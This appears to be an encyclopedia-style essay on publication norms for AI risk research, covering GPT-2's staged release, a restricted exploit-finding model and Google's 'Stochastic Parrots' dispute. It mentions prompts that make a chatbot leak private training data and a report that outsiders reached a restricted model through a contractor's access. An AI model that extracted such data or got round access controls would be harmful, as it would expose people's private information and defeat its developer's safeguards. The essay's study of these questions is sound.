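# Disclosing the risks of AI systems: publication norms, suppressed and withdrawn research, and trust

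## Who decides whether a finding about AI risk is published

Publication norms in AI research are the customs and rules for when, how and where researchers make their work public. They matter most for research on risk, meaning the ways an AI system can harm its users, help an attacker or behave as its developer did not intend. Machine-learning researchers long shared their work almost by default. OpenAI departed from that practice in 2019, when it held back the full version of its text generator GPT-2 for fear of misuse, and Google did so in 2020, when it asked its researchers to withdraw a paper on the dangers of large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. Researchers, companies and governments have argued ever since about who may see such findings and who decides.

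Companies have a large say in which findings are published because they produce so much of the influential research. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) examined a sample of generative AI papers from 2020 to March 2025, with 1,527 from companies and 3,578 from universities. The company papers averaged 78 citations each, compared with 22 for the university papers. Companies dominated citations even more in research on safety and reliability.

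### A finding on its way to print

In a hypothetical case, a scientist at a company that sells a chatbot discovers that a certain kind of prompt makes the chatbot print private data from its training text, such as home addresses and phone numbers. She has the prompts, several hundred leaked records and a theory of the cause, and she writes a paper.

The paper must pass her employer's publication review before she may submit or post it. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) that scientists in the technology industry generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish. Her manager or a company lawyer can ask for cuts or more experiments, hold the draft until engineers have repaired the chatbot, or refuse permission. Current and former employees said in Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists'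 Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020) that Google's standard review looked for slips such as the disclosure of trade secrets. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* describes a real case similar to the invented one. Google's lawyers changed a paper about extracting training data from language models, and Nicholas Carlini, a co-author, wrote to hundreds of colleagues that the edits were "deeply insidious". Reviews normally happen out of sight, so if the company refuses permission, outsiders will not learn that the paper existed unless somebody leaks it.

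If the company approves and the researcher submits the paper to a conference, formal power shifts to the authors. NeurIPS (2026), a leading machine-learning conference, lets authors withdraw a submission at any point in the reviewing process. An employer that changes its mind has to get its employees to withdraw the paper, which may not be difficult.

An author may also post a preprint, a public copy that appears before peer review, which NeurIPS permits. Posting is probably the step that most affects who controls the finding. The author can delete a submission to the preprint server arXiv until arXiv announces it, but afterwards nobody can completely remove it. Under the rules in arXiv's *Withdrawing an article*, a withdrawal creates a new version with a public statement of the reason, and the full text of earlier versions stays available. A company that wants to stop a paper therefore has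 a strong incentive to act before arXiv announces it.

Peer reviewers then judge the work and can recommend rejection. They can also flag an ethical problem, which sends the paper to ethics reviewers, who advise and suggest mitigations but cannot reject it. The program chairs, who run the selection, can reject a paper on ethical grounds whatever its scientific merit, though rejection does not take down the preprint. In its call for ethics reviewers, NeurIPS (2026) describes such rejections as rare and adds that authors in past cases received guidance and an invitation to resubmit. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2021 survey of machine-learning researchers, mentions four papers that one conference rejected on ethical grounds.

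Under the NeurIPS code of ethics, authors who expose a security vulnerability should follow the disclosure procedures of the system's owner. For a university researcher, that means writing to the company. The scientist in the invented case works for the owner, so the same organisation sets the terms of disclosure both as owner and as employer.

Conferences and journals can reverse a decision to publish. NeurIPS reserves the right to investigate breaches of its code after publication and to revoke a paper's published status, and journals can retract papers.

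### What, to whom and when

People who argue about whether to "publish" a finding often mean different things by the word. A scientist who finds that a chatbot leaks private data could disclose only that fact. She could add the evidence: how many records leaked, from which version of the model, and under what test conditions. She could also release the prompts that caused the leak. Users deciding what to type into the chatbot need only the fact, while other scientists need the evidence and usually the prompts. Attackers want the prompts too, which may be a good reason to withhold them, but that doesn't by itself justify concealing the leak.

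A researcher who finds a risk in an AI system could tell the developer, a government body, a few selected experts or everyone. Computer security has a settled custom, coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a bug usually tells the software's makers before the public, as Partnership on AI's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* explains. AI companies have adopted this custom unevenly. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 46 explained, with varying clarity, how to report a flaw specific to AI. Most commonly, vendors had not updated their policies for AI.

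An outsider who wants to report a flaw in an AI system faces a confusing mix of reporting systems. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 of them, run by developers, security bodies and incident databases. Three let the reporter stay anonymous and nine allowed public disclosure. One form had 7 fields and another had 53. Recipients do not pass reports on by default, so a researcher whose prompts expose a flaw in five companies' chatbots has to notify each company herself. Many people post the flaw on social media instead.

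Timing is a separate choice. A researcher might publish at once, after a repair, or on a fixed date whether or not the repair is ready. She might also use staged release, which means publishing in steps and watching for misuse between them. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) points out that researchers can release different parts of a project in different ways and at different times, so their options are not limited to "open" and "closed".

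Several terms for holding work back sound alike, and news reports often swap them.

| Term | Who acts | What readers can still see |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal of permission | The employer, before submission | Nothing, unless someone leaks the draft |
| Embargo | Authors and developer, or author and employer, by agreement | Nothing until the agreed date, then the paper |
| Redaction | Usually the company whose system or secrets the report describes | The report, with passages missing |
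| Withdrawal | The authors, sometimes at an institution's request | On arXiv, the earlier versions and a stated reason; at a conference, whatever its rules provide |
| Retraction | The journal or publisher | Normally the paper, with a notice that readers should not rely on it |

NISO's *Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), a publishing standard, applies the word "retraction" to work so flawed, whether through honest error or misconduct, that its findings cannot be relied on. It uses "removal" for the rare case in which a publisher takes down the full text, for instance because the text endangers privacy or public health. Editors who have serious doubts but not enough information to decide can issue an expression of concern in the meantime. The authors' institution cannot veto these decisions. Under August 2025 guidelines from the Committee on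 Publication Ethics, which advises journals, editors should not delay a retraction because an institution is slow or uncooperative, according to Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more*.

Suppression means preventing publication because a finding is unwelcome. Anyone who uses the word is therefore alleging a motive, which is not true of the terms in the table. A refusal, an embargo or a redaction may or may not be suppression.

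### The argument for disclosure

The argument starts from the fact that the people at risk, whose addresses are in the chatbot's training text, did not agree to the danger and cannot protect themselves against something nobody has told them about. This is hard to dispute, but it supports less than people sometimes claim, because a clear warning would serve most of those people and hardly any of them have a use for the prompts.

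A further premise is that outsiders can check the claim. Companies choose what to measure and how strictly to test it, and those choices can decide the result. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give an example from Meta, the owner of Facebook. In one study of benefits to users' well-being, the company's researchers counted a result as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that strong less than 10 per cent of the time. Studies of possible harms around the 2020 US election, which Meta collaborated on, used a stricter test that corrected for the number of comparisons. One of them found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who had left the platform. The probability of chance alone producing a result at least that strong was 1.5 per cent before the correction and 7.6 per cent after it. The study therefore reported no significant effect, although 7.6 per cent would have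 passed the test used for benefits. Correcting for many comparisons is respectable practice, and the difference between the tests may not have been deliberate. But critics could spot it only because the papers were public and described their methods.

Another premise of the argument is that repairs and rules depend on evidence. Longpre and colleagues point out that developers cannot find every critical flaw themselves, particularly when customers use a system in ways they never considered. A flaw in one chatbot may also exist in competing ones, whose engineers cannot look for it if they have not heard of it. Lawmakers generally want proof that a profitable product causes harm before they act against it, and the manufacturer may have that proof. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite asbestos companies, which were among the first to notice damage to workers' lungs and kept quiet for decades.

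These premises strongly support telling the public that the leak exists and giving the evidence to people who can test it. They give weaker support for publishing a working set of prompts before the company has fixed the chatbot. The need to check the finding is still a reason to publish them, since nobody can fully reproduce an attack without knowing what it was. Under the NeurIPS code, authors should provide enough information to reproduce their results and also take a responsible approach to release, but the code doesn't explain how to do both.

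### The argument for restraint

Some details of a finding help attackers. If a scientist publishes prompts that still make a chatbot reveal addresses, anyone can use them to collect addresses. Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, observed that computer security, synthetic biology and nuclear physics already have established debates about restricting publication, and argued that machine learning should have one too, for work such as video synthesis and the automatic detection of software vulnerabilities. Whittlestone (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, found support for both openness and restriction in the Montréal Declaration for Responsible AI. One of its principles is that AI research should stay open and accessible to all, and another is that it is prudent to restrict access when misuse is highly probable and would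 endanger public health or safety.

Most of the disagreement is over whether those two conditions, serious harm and high probability, are met. People disagree about whether attackers would have found the prompts within a month anyway, and whether the company can repair the fault. Secrecy mostly keeps the victims from learning about the danger if attackers already know the method and no repair is coming, but waiting a week to publish does little harm if nobody else knows and a repair will be ready by then.

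Employers also have legitimate secrets. To explain why the chatbot leaks, the paper might have to describe how the company filters its training data, which competitors would like to know. The leaked records are also confidential, and publishing them as evidence would repeat the harm. These are good reasons to cut particular passages, but they don't obviously justify stopping the paper.

Another objection is that weak results mislead, and unlike the others, it can apply to a whole paper. For example, the scientist may have tested an old version of the model, or the "private" addresses may have come from a public business directory. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) described unsupported claims that other researchers went on to cite thousands of times, and it blamed some of the confusion in public debate on research papers that described machines loosely and in human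 terms. Researchers may also go on citing a paper uncritically after it is retracted. An employer that insists on better experiments may therefore be helping everyone, but the objection is fair only if the employer holds flattering papers to the same standard.

### Information hazards

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced "information hazard", the usual term for the worry about dangerous details. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines it as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false or shoddy results, however much damage they do.

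He classified the hazards partly by what is disclosed. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or, in the invented case, the exact prompts. An idea hazard comes from a general idea. A skilled attacker who learns only that chatbots can recite their training text may work out the prompts alone, and sometimes people start trying to do something just because they learn it is possible. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to something already public. An attacker has many methods to choose from and may pick one because a paper about it is widely discussed. This complicates the advice to reveal the risk and withhold the method, because revealing the risk alone can also create some hazard.

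Bostrom warned that clumsy attempts to suppress a topic often backfire, because an adversary may infer that the secret is valuable. His example was *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

People who invoke the concept of an information hazard often overlook two of its limits. First, Bostrom set out to catalogue harms and expressly did not weigh them against the benefits of openness. Second, a hazard is always a hazard to somebody. Bostrom noted that a criminal faces one when the police might learn where he is, and his list also includes a firm's risk of losing intellectual property and a category for embarrassment. In that broad sense, the scientist's paper is an information hazard to her employer even if it would make every user safer. Deciding whether to withhold a hazardous finding therefore requires knowing who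 would be harmed and whether they ought to be protected.

### The unilateralist's curse

Good intentions do not solve the problem when several people hold the same information. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, showed why with a simple calculation. Suppose that publishing the prompts really would do more harm than good, and that ten researchers have each discovered them. Each one judges honestly and independently, and each has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding that publication would help. The prompts stay private only if all ten judge correctly. The chance of that is 0.9 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 35 per cent. So the chance that somebody publishes is about 65 per cent, although each individual is right nine times in ten. In general, for *N* people who each err with probability *p*, the chance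 of a mistaken publication is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

If several researchers have the same harmful finding, any one of them can publish it, so the least cautious person decides for the whole group. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one does is 41 per cent with five researchers and 88 per cent with twenty. In the fuller model in "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity", people are less likely to misjudge a publication that would be very harmful, so the problem is worst when the harms only slightly outweigh the benefits.

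The same arithmetic makes publication less likely when any one person can block it. Suppose a paper would do good, and four company reviewers can each stop it. If each independently has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly judging it harmful, the chance that at least one of them stops it is 34 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the unilateralist's curse in reverse. It deserves more attention than it usually gets in arguments about AI, because a scientist inside a company often faces several people who can each veto publication, while independent researchers who have found the same flaw face none.

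They propose a "principle of conformity", under which someone in this position should become less willing to act alone. She can pool information with the others, discount her own judgement because she may be the outlier, or defer to a vote or an existing institution. If the ten researchers voted, a majority would wrongly favour publication roughly one time in 7,000. That figure assumes they err independently, which is probably untrue of colleagues who work for the same company and own shares in it. The paper concedes that consulting people can also be self-defeating, because the scientist may have to reveal the finding to ask whether to reveal it.

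Bostrom and colleagues raise a historical objection to their own argument. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the US war in Vietnam, and most people with access to those documents would presumably have voted against the leak. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a reply on an internet forum, emphasises their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. Bostrom and colleagues answer the objection by suggesting that people may remember successful mavericks better, and that the vote might have gone Ellsberg's way if it had included outsiders. The second answer is a large concession, because it makes the result depend on who votes. The chatbot company's staff and the people whose addresses its chatbot leaks could easily vote differently, and the arithmetic does not determine which group should count.

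### Four reasons for holding work back

An institution may hold back a paper because it contains dangerous content, reveals commercial secrets, is poor work, or would hurt the institution's reputation. The arguments for restraint cover the first three reasons but not the last, and a company that withholds a paper to protect its reputation has a strong motive to cite one of the others.

Outsiders can't tell the four reasons apart, because in each case they see no paper. The reasons also overlap. The scientist's prompts are dangerous and embarrassing, and they may expose how the company trains its models. Reviewers may also vote to wait for different reasons, such as a security engineer's worry about attackers and a press officer's worry about headlines.

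A dispute at Meta shows that the same deletion of data can be explained as suppression or as privacy protection. Four staff members gave the US Congress internal documents and alleged that the company had hidden research on risks to children who use its apps and virtual-reality headsets. They said that Meta deleted evidence of harm, and that its lawyers advised researchers not to collect certain sensitive data, to avoid trouble with regulators. Meta replied that any such deletions would have been to protect minors' privacy. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who recount the case, take it as evidence of suppression. But companies do have a duty to protect children's data, and a deletion alone does not establish the motive for it.

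Published work can also leave doubt about whether a company has withheld other results. Facebook employees reported that hate speech fell after the company banned several key accounts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no paper from the company about a measure that failed. They suspect that earlier attempts failed and went unpublished, but they cannot confirm this without the company's internal records.

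Someone inside the review has better evidence than outsiders do of why a company refuses to publish a paper. The scientist can offer to cut the prompts, which should satisfy a reviewer worried about attackers. She can also remove the passage on training data or spend another month on experiments. If the company still refuses after she has done all of that, concern for its reputation becomes the likelier explanation. But her offers and the company's answers are usually confidential.

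## GPT-2 and the case for holding back research that could be misused

OpenAI's handling of its text generator GPT-2 is easier to study than most cases of withheld research, because the company announced what it was holding back and explained why. GPT-2 can write whole paragraphs by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI trained it on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as its predecessor. It wrote something reasonable about half the time on well-covered subjects such as Brexit, but it sometimes made errors such as describing fires burning under water.

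OpenAI announced GPT-2 in *Better language models and their implications* on 14 February 2019, and released a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model alongside it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the parameters of the larger versions because it feared people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online and mass-produce spam and abuse. OpenAI conceded that some researchers could rebuild the model, and said it was not sure that withholding these materials was right. It hoped to limit how many organisations could publish an equivalent at first, and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

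OpenAI at first promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted staged release and began sharing the two largest versions privately with selected partners.

| Month in 2019 | Size of the version OpenAI released | What came with it |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Technical paper and code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four versions |
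| August | 774 million | A template contract for sharing models and a report on social impacts |
| November | 1.5 billion | A detector for GPT-2's text and an updated report |

### What OpenAI and its partners measured

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed news stories written by GPT-2. OpenAI reported in August that 72 per cent of one group judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had picked out the better GPT-2 samples, as a propagandist might. The appendix to *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate* (2020) describes one stage with small groups, of 125 people for each version of a single story about North Korea.

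Kreps and McCain then repeated the work without the hand-picking. OpenAI reported credibility scores of 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million version and 6.91 for the largest. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the report OpenAI published with the final release, readers who noticed errors often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. OpenAI cited the small gain between the two largest versions as a reason to release the last one. That reasoning is somewhat weak, because a developer who compares each version only with the one already public can find every gain small even if the total gain is large.

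OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the largest version of GPT-2 about 95 per cent of the time, but OpenAI had estimated that a working system would need 99.9 to 99.99 per cent. Suppose a website receives a million posts, 10,000 of them from GPT-2, and the detector errs on 5 per cent of each kind. It catches 9,500 of the posts from GPT-2 and wrongly flags 49,500 written by people. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent, it wrongly flags only 990. Attackers can also make detection harder by retraining the model. When OpenAI retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews, the accuracy of a simpler detector fell from at least 83 per cent to 76 per cent.

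Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies showed that GPT-2 could be misused. They retrained it on extremist writing from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and it produced consistent propaganda for each. OpenAI monitored public forums with a history of disinformation and hate campaigns. It found people discussing misuse but no sign that they were writing code for it, and most seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of GPT-2 had prompted the discussion, which would make this an example of Bostrom's attention hazard. They acknowledged that such monitoring could easily miss governments and skilled criminals.

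In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and released the full model. By then other developers had published larger models. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule partly to give the field a complete test case.

### Objections and replications

Some people suspected OpenAI of seeking publicity, and the suspicion has lasted. Hindustan Times' *Project Glasswing aims to secure the world's software, and Anthropic's mythology*, published in April 2026, treated the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to share as closer to marketing folklore than to a debate about safety. OpenAI had presented the decision as an experiment and pointed to similar debates in biotechnology and computer security. That doesn't settle its motive, and a company can welcome attention while sincerely worrying about misuse. But if Solaiman and colleagues were right about the forums, the attention had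 a downside.

A more practical objection was that, without the parameters, data or training code, scientists could check OpenAI's results only by paying to train a model themselves. The online magazine The Gradient published both sides of the debate in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* and *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*. Defenders of OpenAI's decision argued that fake media had never been so easy to produce and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. OpenAI partly addressed the concern about replication by giving four research institutions access to the larger versions and publishing about 250,000 sample outputs for each version and setting. But the access agreements took a long time to negotiate, and Solaiman and colleagues recognised that private sharing could put researchers with little computing power at a disadvantage.

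Critics also said that withholding GPT-2 was futile because others could rebuild it. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had done so. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, planned to publish his version but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, master's students at Brown University, published theirs in August, partly to show that the model could be replicated. The episode resembles the unilateralist's curse, in which one willing group is enough to release what others would withhold, although Gokaslan and Cohen would deny that publishing was a mistake.

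OpenAI replied that it had wanted time and had never expected to prevent replication. It got about six months before the Brown release. It also influenced other developers somewhat. The company Hugging Face and the team behind Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, held back their larger models for a while.

### Whether publication helps attackers or defenders more

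Both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. Gokaslan objected that people who find software flaws often wait only about a month before publishing, while OpenAI waited several months. Richard Socher, chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised the delay, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team released one, he accepted that they were dangerous and argued that researchers therefore needed access to build defences. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, asked whether the comparison with software holds.

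Shevlane and Dafoe ask how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. It adds little for attackers who would have discovered the same thing anyway, or who cannot use it. It most helps attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but not to discover it. Defenders benefit if the publication tells them something new, a defence exists, and they can spread that defence without too much expense or effort.

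This test usually favours disclosing software flaws. The maker can often write a patch within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to users, which removes the flaw. Attackers may well find the flaw anyway, so keeping it secret gains little. The test weighs against publishing research on enriching uranium, because a centrifuge design helps a country build a bomb but doesn't help other countries defend themselves against one.

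Shevlane and Dafoe argued that much AI misuse is harder to defend against than a software flaw because it exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals used synthetic speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone, relying on people's habit of trusting a familiar voice. That habit is useful, and nobody can patch it. A detector might help, but the telephone company would have to monitor calls and would wrongly flag some real ones. Attackers can also train their systems to evade a freely available detector.

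Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research would. Their conclusion depends mainly on how hard it is to defend against misuse and on who would have made the discovery without the paper. They considered only deliberate misuse and left out the other benefits of open science, which they said might outweigh the harm.

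They also told researchers to disregard the chance that another group would soon publish the same work, and to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Many critics of OpenAI would reject this advice. If everyone uses the excuse that someone else will publish, nobody holds anything back. But a laboratory that waits while its rivals publish puts itself at a disadvantage and protects hardly anyone.

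GPT-2 fits the framework fairly well. A government with its own AI researchers could have trained a similar model from the paper, and an unskilled troll would have struggled to run one. The people in between, who could write a spam program but could not afford to train the model, had the most to gain from the trained parameters. Solaiman and colleagues likewise expected staged release to affect mainly attackers of low and middling skill. Among defenders, large platforms such as Facebook had the expertise to build their own models for study, and the available detectors were too inaccurate to use alone. These points support OpenAI's decision to publish the paper and delay the parameters, but they do not show that the delay prevented much harm, because there was little evidence on the forums that people in the middle group were trying to cause any.

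### Rules for authors and conferences

NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference, began requiring a statement of broader impact in 2020, in which authors discussed the possible consequences of their work for society. In 2021 it introduced a checklist that also covered reproducibility, transparency and research ethics. The same year, Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations:

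- Researchers should report more in their papers, including the likely consequences and the computing power they used.
- They should make discussion of harmful consequences normal.
- Research managers should review those consequences earlier, before a paper is ready.
- Managers should commend staff who identify them.
- Conferences and journals should make engagement with consequences part of peer review.
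- They should set up a separate process to review papers for risk.

The recommendation to commend staff is important because researchers who expect trouble for reporting a risk have a reason not to look for one. Partnership on AI also listed ways its advice might go wrong, such as creating a false sense of security or curtailing scientific inquiry. It had found no consensus among researchers, some of whom thought the consequences of their work were outside their remit.

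NeurIPS has since adopted much of this through its code of ethics and separate ethics review, both in force in 2026. These rules apply only to people who submit papers. A company can release a model on its own website without submitting a paper, so the conferences could not have stopped OpenAI from publishing GPT-2 or made it share the model.

*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed closing part of that gap with a neutral "staged release board" that would choose who gets early access to a model. Outside testers would then not have to fear losing access if they reported something unflattering. Developers themselves chose who got early access in both GPT-2's release and the most prominent restricted release since.

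### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it did not plan to release generally. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. It found one flaw that had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software. Anthropic wanted them to repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

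Shevlane and Dafoe's test supports this restriction more clearly than the one on GPT-2, because defenders with early access can patch the flaws they find. But Shevlane and Dafoe assumed that patches are quick and easy, and Mythos Preview found flaws faster than people could repair them. By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. In open-source software, much of which volunteers maintain, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws, and the maintainers had patched 75. Some maintainers asked for fewer reports. *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026) adds that Anthropic was probably undercounting patches and that the usual 90-day period for repairs had not yet ended.

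Sources disagree about how long a head start the defenders had. In June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that many other companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) cites a much earlier rival. On 30 April, about three weeks after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that another developer's model scored 71.4 per cent on expert-level tasks, against 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview had a wide lead on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, scoring 57.2 against 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026). The restriction probably gave defenders more time to prepare for the building of attacks than for simpler hacking.

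Restricted models can also leak. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that somebody leaked the parameters of the image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022, 12 days after its developer opened a hosted version. TechRadar's *Mythos accessed by unauthorized users as Anthropic says 'We're investigating'* relayed a Bloomberg report that outsiders were using Mythos Preview with help from someone who had access through a contractor. The outsiders reportedly had no malicious plans. Anthropic said it had no evidence that the access went beyond the contractor's systems.

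Anthropic has since moved from restricting the whole model to restricting some of its uses. It sells Claude Fable 5.2 to the public and offers Claude Mythos 5.2 only to vetted organisations working on security and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes the two as the same underlying model, with safeguards in Fable that block or limit risky work. Protection against misuse now depends on those safeguards and on the vetting.

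The absence of a disaster would not show that restraint worked. Epoch AI, a research group, notes the argument that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security tests and launched without causing a catastrophe. The danger may have been exaggerated, or GPT-5.5's own safeguards and the early repairs may have helped. OpenAI had the same difficulty with GPT-2, since it would expect little misuse whether the delay had worked or the danger had been small.

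Investigators would get better evidence by comparing, for each serious flaw, the day most users had installed the patch with the day attackers first had a model able to find the flaw. They could also compare break-ins at Anthropic's partners with break-ins at similar organisations that had no access. Anthropic chose large and probably well-defended partners, so the comparison would have to allow for that. They could also run the public models of April 2026 on the unpatched software. If those models readily found the same flaws, attackers could have found them too, and keeping Mythos Preview from the public gave much less protection than Anthropic hoped.

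## Google's request to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

In November 2020, a Google executive told the researcher Timnit Gebru to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove the names of its Google authors. Google did not announce the request, whereas OpenAI had explained publicly what it was withholding when it held back GPT-2. The public learned of Google's request in December, after Gebru lost her job. She says Google fired her, and Google says she resigned.

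Gebru was co-leader of Google's Ethical AI team and known for a study showing that facial recognition was less accurate for women and people of colour. Google said publicly that her paper was not good enough, and she called its intervention censorship. Gebru and her co-authors published the paper anyway, so outsiders can compare Google's objections with the text, which is seldom possible when a company tries to stop a paper.

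### What the paper argued

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They reviewed earlier research and reported no new experiments. In *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru*, Simonite (2021) quotes an academic who read the submitted version of the paper and found it "middle of the road".

Bender and colleagues begin with energy use, citing an estimate by Emma Strubell and others that developing one language model with an automated design search had emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for an average person. They added that the people harmed by these emissions are rarely the people who benefit from the models. Rising seas may submerge the Maldives by 2100, for example, but nobody was building comparable models for Dhivehi, the language spoken there.

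Bender and colleagues also objected to training models on text that nobody had examined. Even a huge collection of web pages may not represent humanity. OpenAI gathered GPT-2's training text by following links from the forum Reddit, and in a 2016 survey 67 per cent of Reddit's US users were men. Filters can skew the text further. The developers of one large collection discarded every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them sexual, and so probably lost many pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Bender and colleagues proposed that developers collect only as much text as they can afford to document.

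Bender and colleagues also worried that research was being misdirected. About 26 per cent of the papers they sampled from three language-technology conferences cited BERT, a language model that Google uses in its search engine. Many researchers were competing to raise scores on tests of language understanding. Bender and colleagues argued that models passed these tests by exploiting accidental clues in the questions, and that higher scores therefore brought nobody closer to a machine that understands language. The competition also took time away from other methods and less-studied languages.

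"Stochastic Parrots" takes its title from its description of a language model as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, without any reference to meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by chance. People habitually assume that fluent text comes from somebody who means something by it, so they supply the meaning themselves and may trust the result too much. Israeli police, for example, arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". Extremists could also use a model to fill a message board with invented supporters, making recruits feel they have company.

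### From submission to publication

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper together. The team grew to seven, five of them at Google. Many people at the company knew about the paper early. In October Gebru mentioned it to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's AI research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it", according to Simonite. Vice reported that she submitted it for internal review on 7 October and Google approved it a day later. The team sent it to FAccT, a conference on fairness and technology scheduled for March 2021.

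In late November, Megan Kacholia, a Google research executive, summoned Gebru to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Gebru recalls Kacholia saying that product leaders and others had judged the paper unacceptable. Gebru had until 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving, to withdraw the paper or remove her name and those of her Google colleagues.

On Thanksgiving Day, Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, read her a list of the paper's supposed flaws, which Kacholia had told him not to send her. According to Gebru's account and notes, the list contained no specific edits. It included criticisms that the paper treated topics "casually" and painted too bleak a picture, and a claim that Google had engineered its own uses of language models to avoid the problems described. The next day Gebru sent Kacholia a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper.

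Kacholia wrote on 30 November asking the authors to confirm that they would comply. On 1 December Gebru offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent review for future research. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team could cope. The same day she wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. She accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices" and urged colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because, she said, they changed nothing.

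Kacholia replied on 2 December that Google could not agree to the conditions. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, adding that parts of the mailing-list email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager".

Dean gave Google's version to staff the next morning, in an email reproduced in Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. He wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless Google met her demands, and that the company accepted "her decision to resign". Gebru said she had only asked to negotiate a last date after her holiday. The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether she resigned or was fired. Gebru did say she would go if Google refused her conditions, and Google refused them. But she proposed to leave later, and Google ended her employment at once, citing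 her conduct as a reason. An employer accepting a resignation does not need such a reason, so "firing" seems the better word, even though she might have left soon afterwards.

FAccT's reviewers accepted the paper, which appeared in March 2021 under four names. Its acknowledgements state that seven people wrote it and that an employer required some of them to remove their names. Google had failed to stop the paper but had kept most of its employees' names off it. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led the Ethical AI team, appeared as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender (2021) named all seven authors in a talk that September, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*.

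### Google's two objections

Dean told staff in an email that the authors had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for reviewers' comments. The dates support his account of when they shared it. He also acknowledged in the email that someone at Google had approved the submission.

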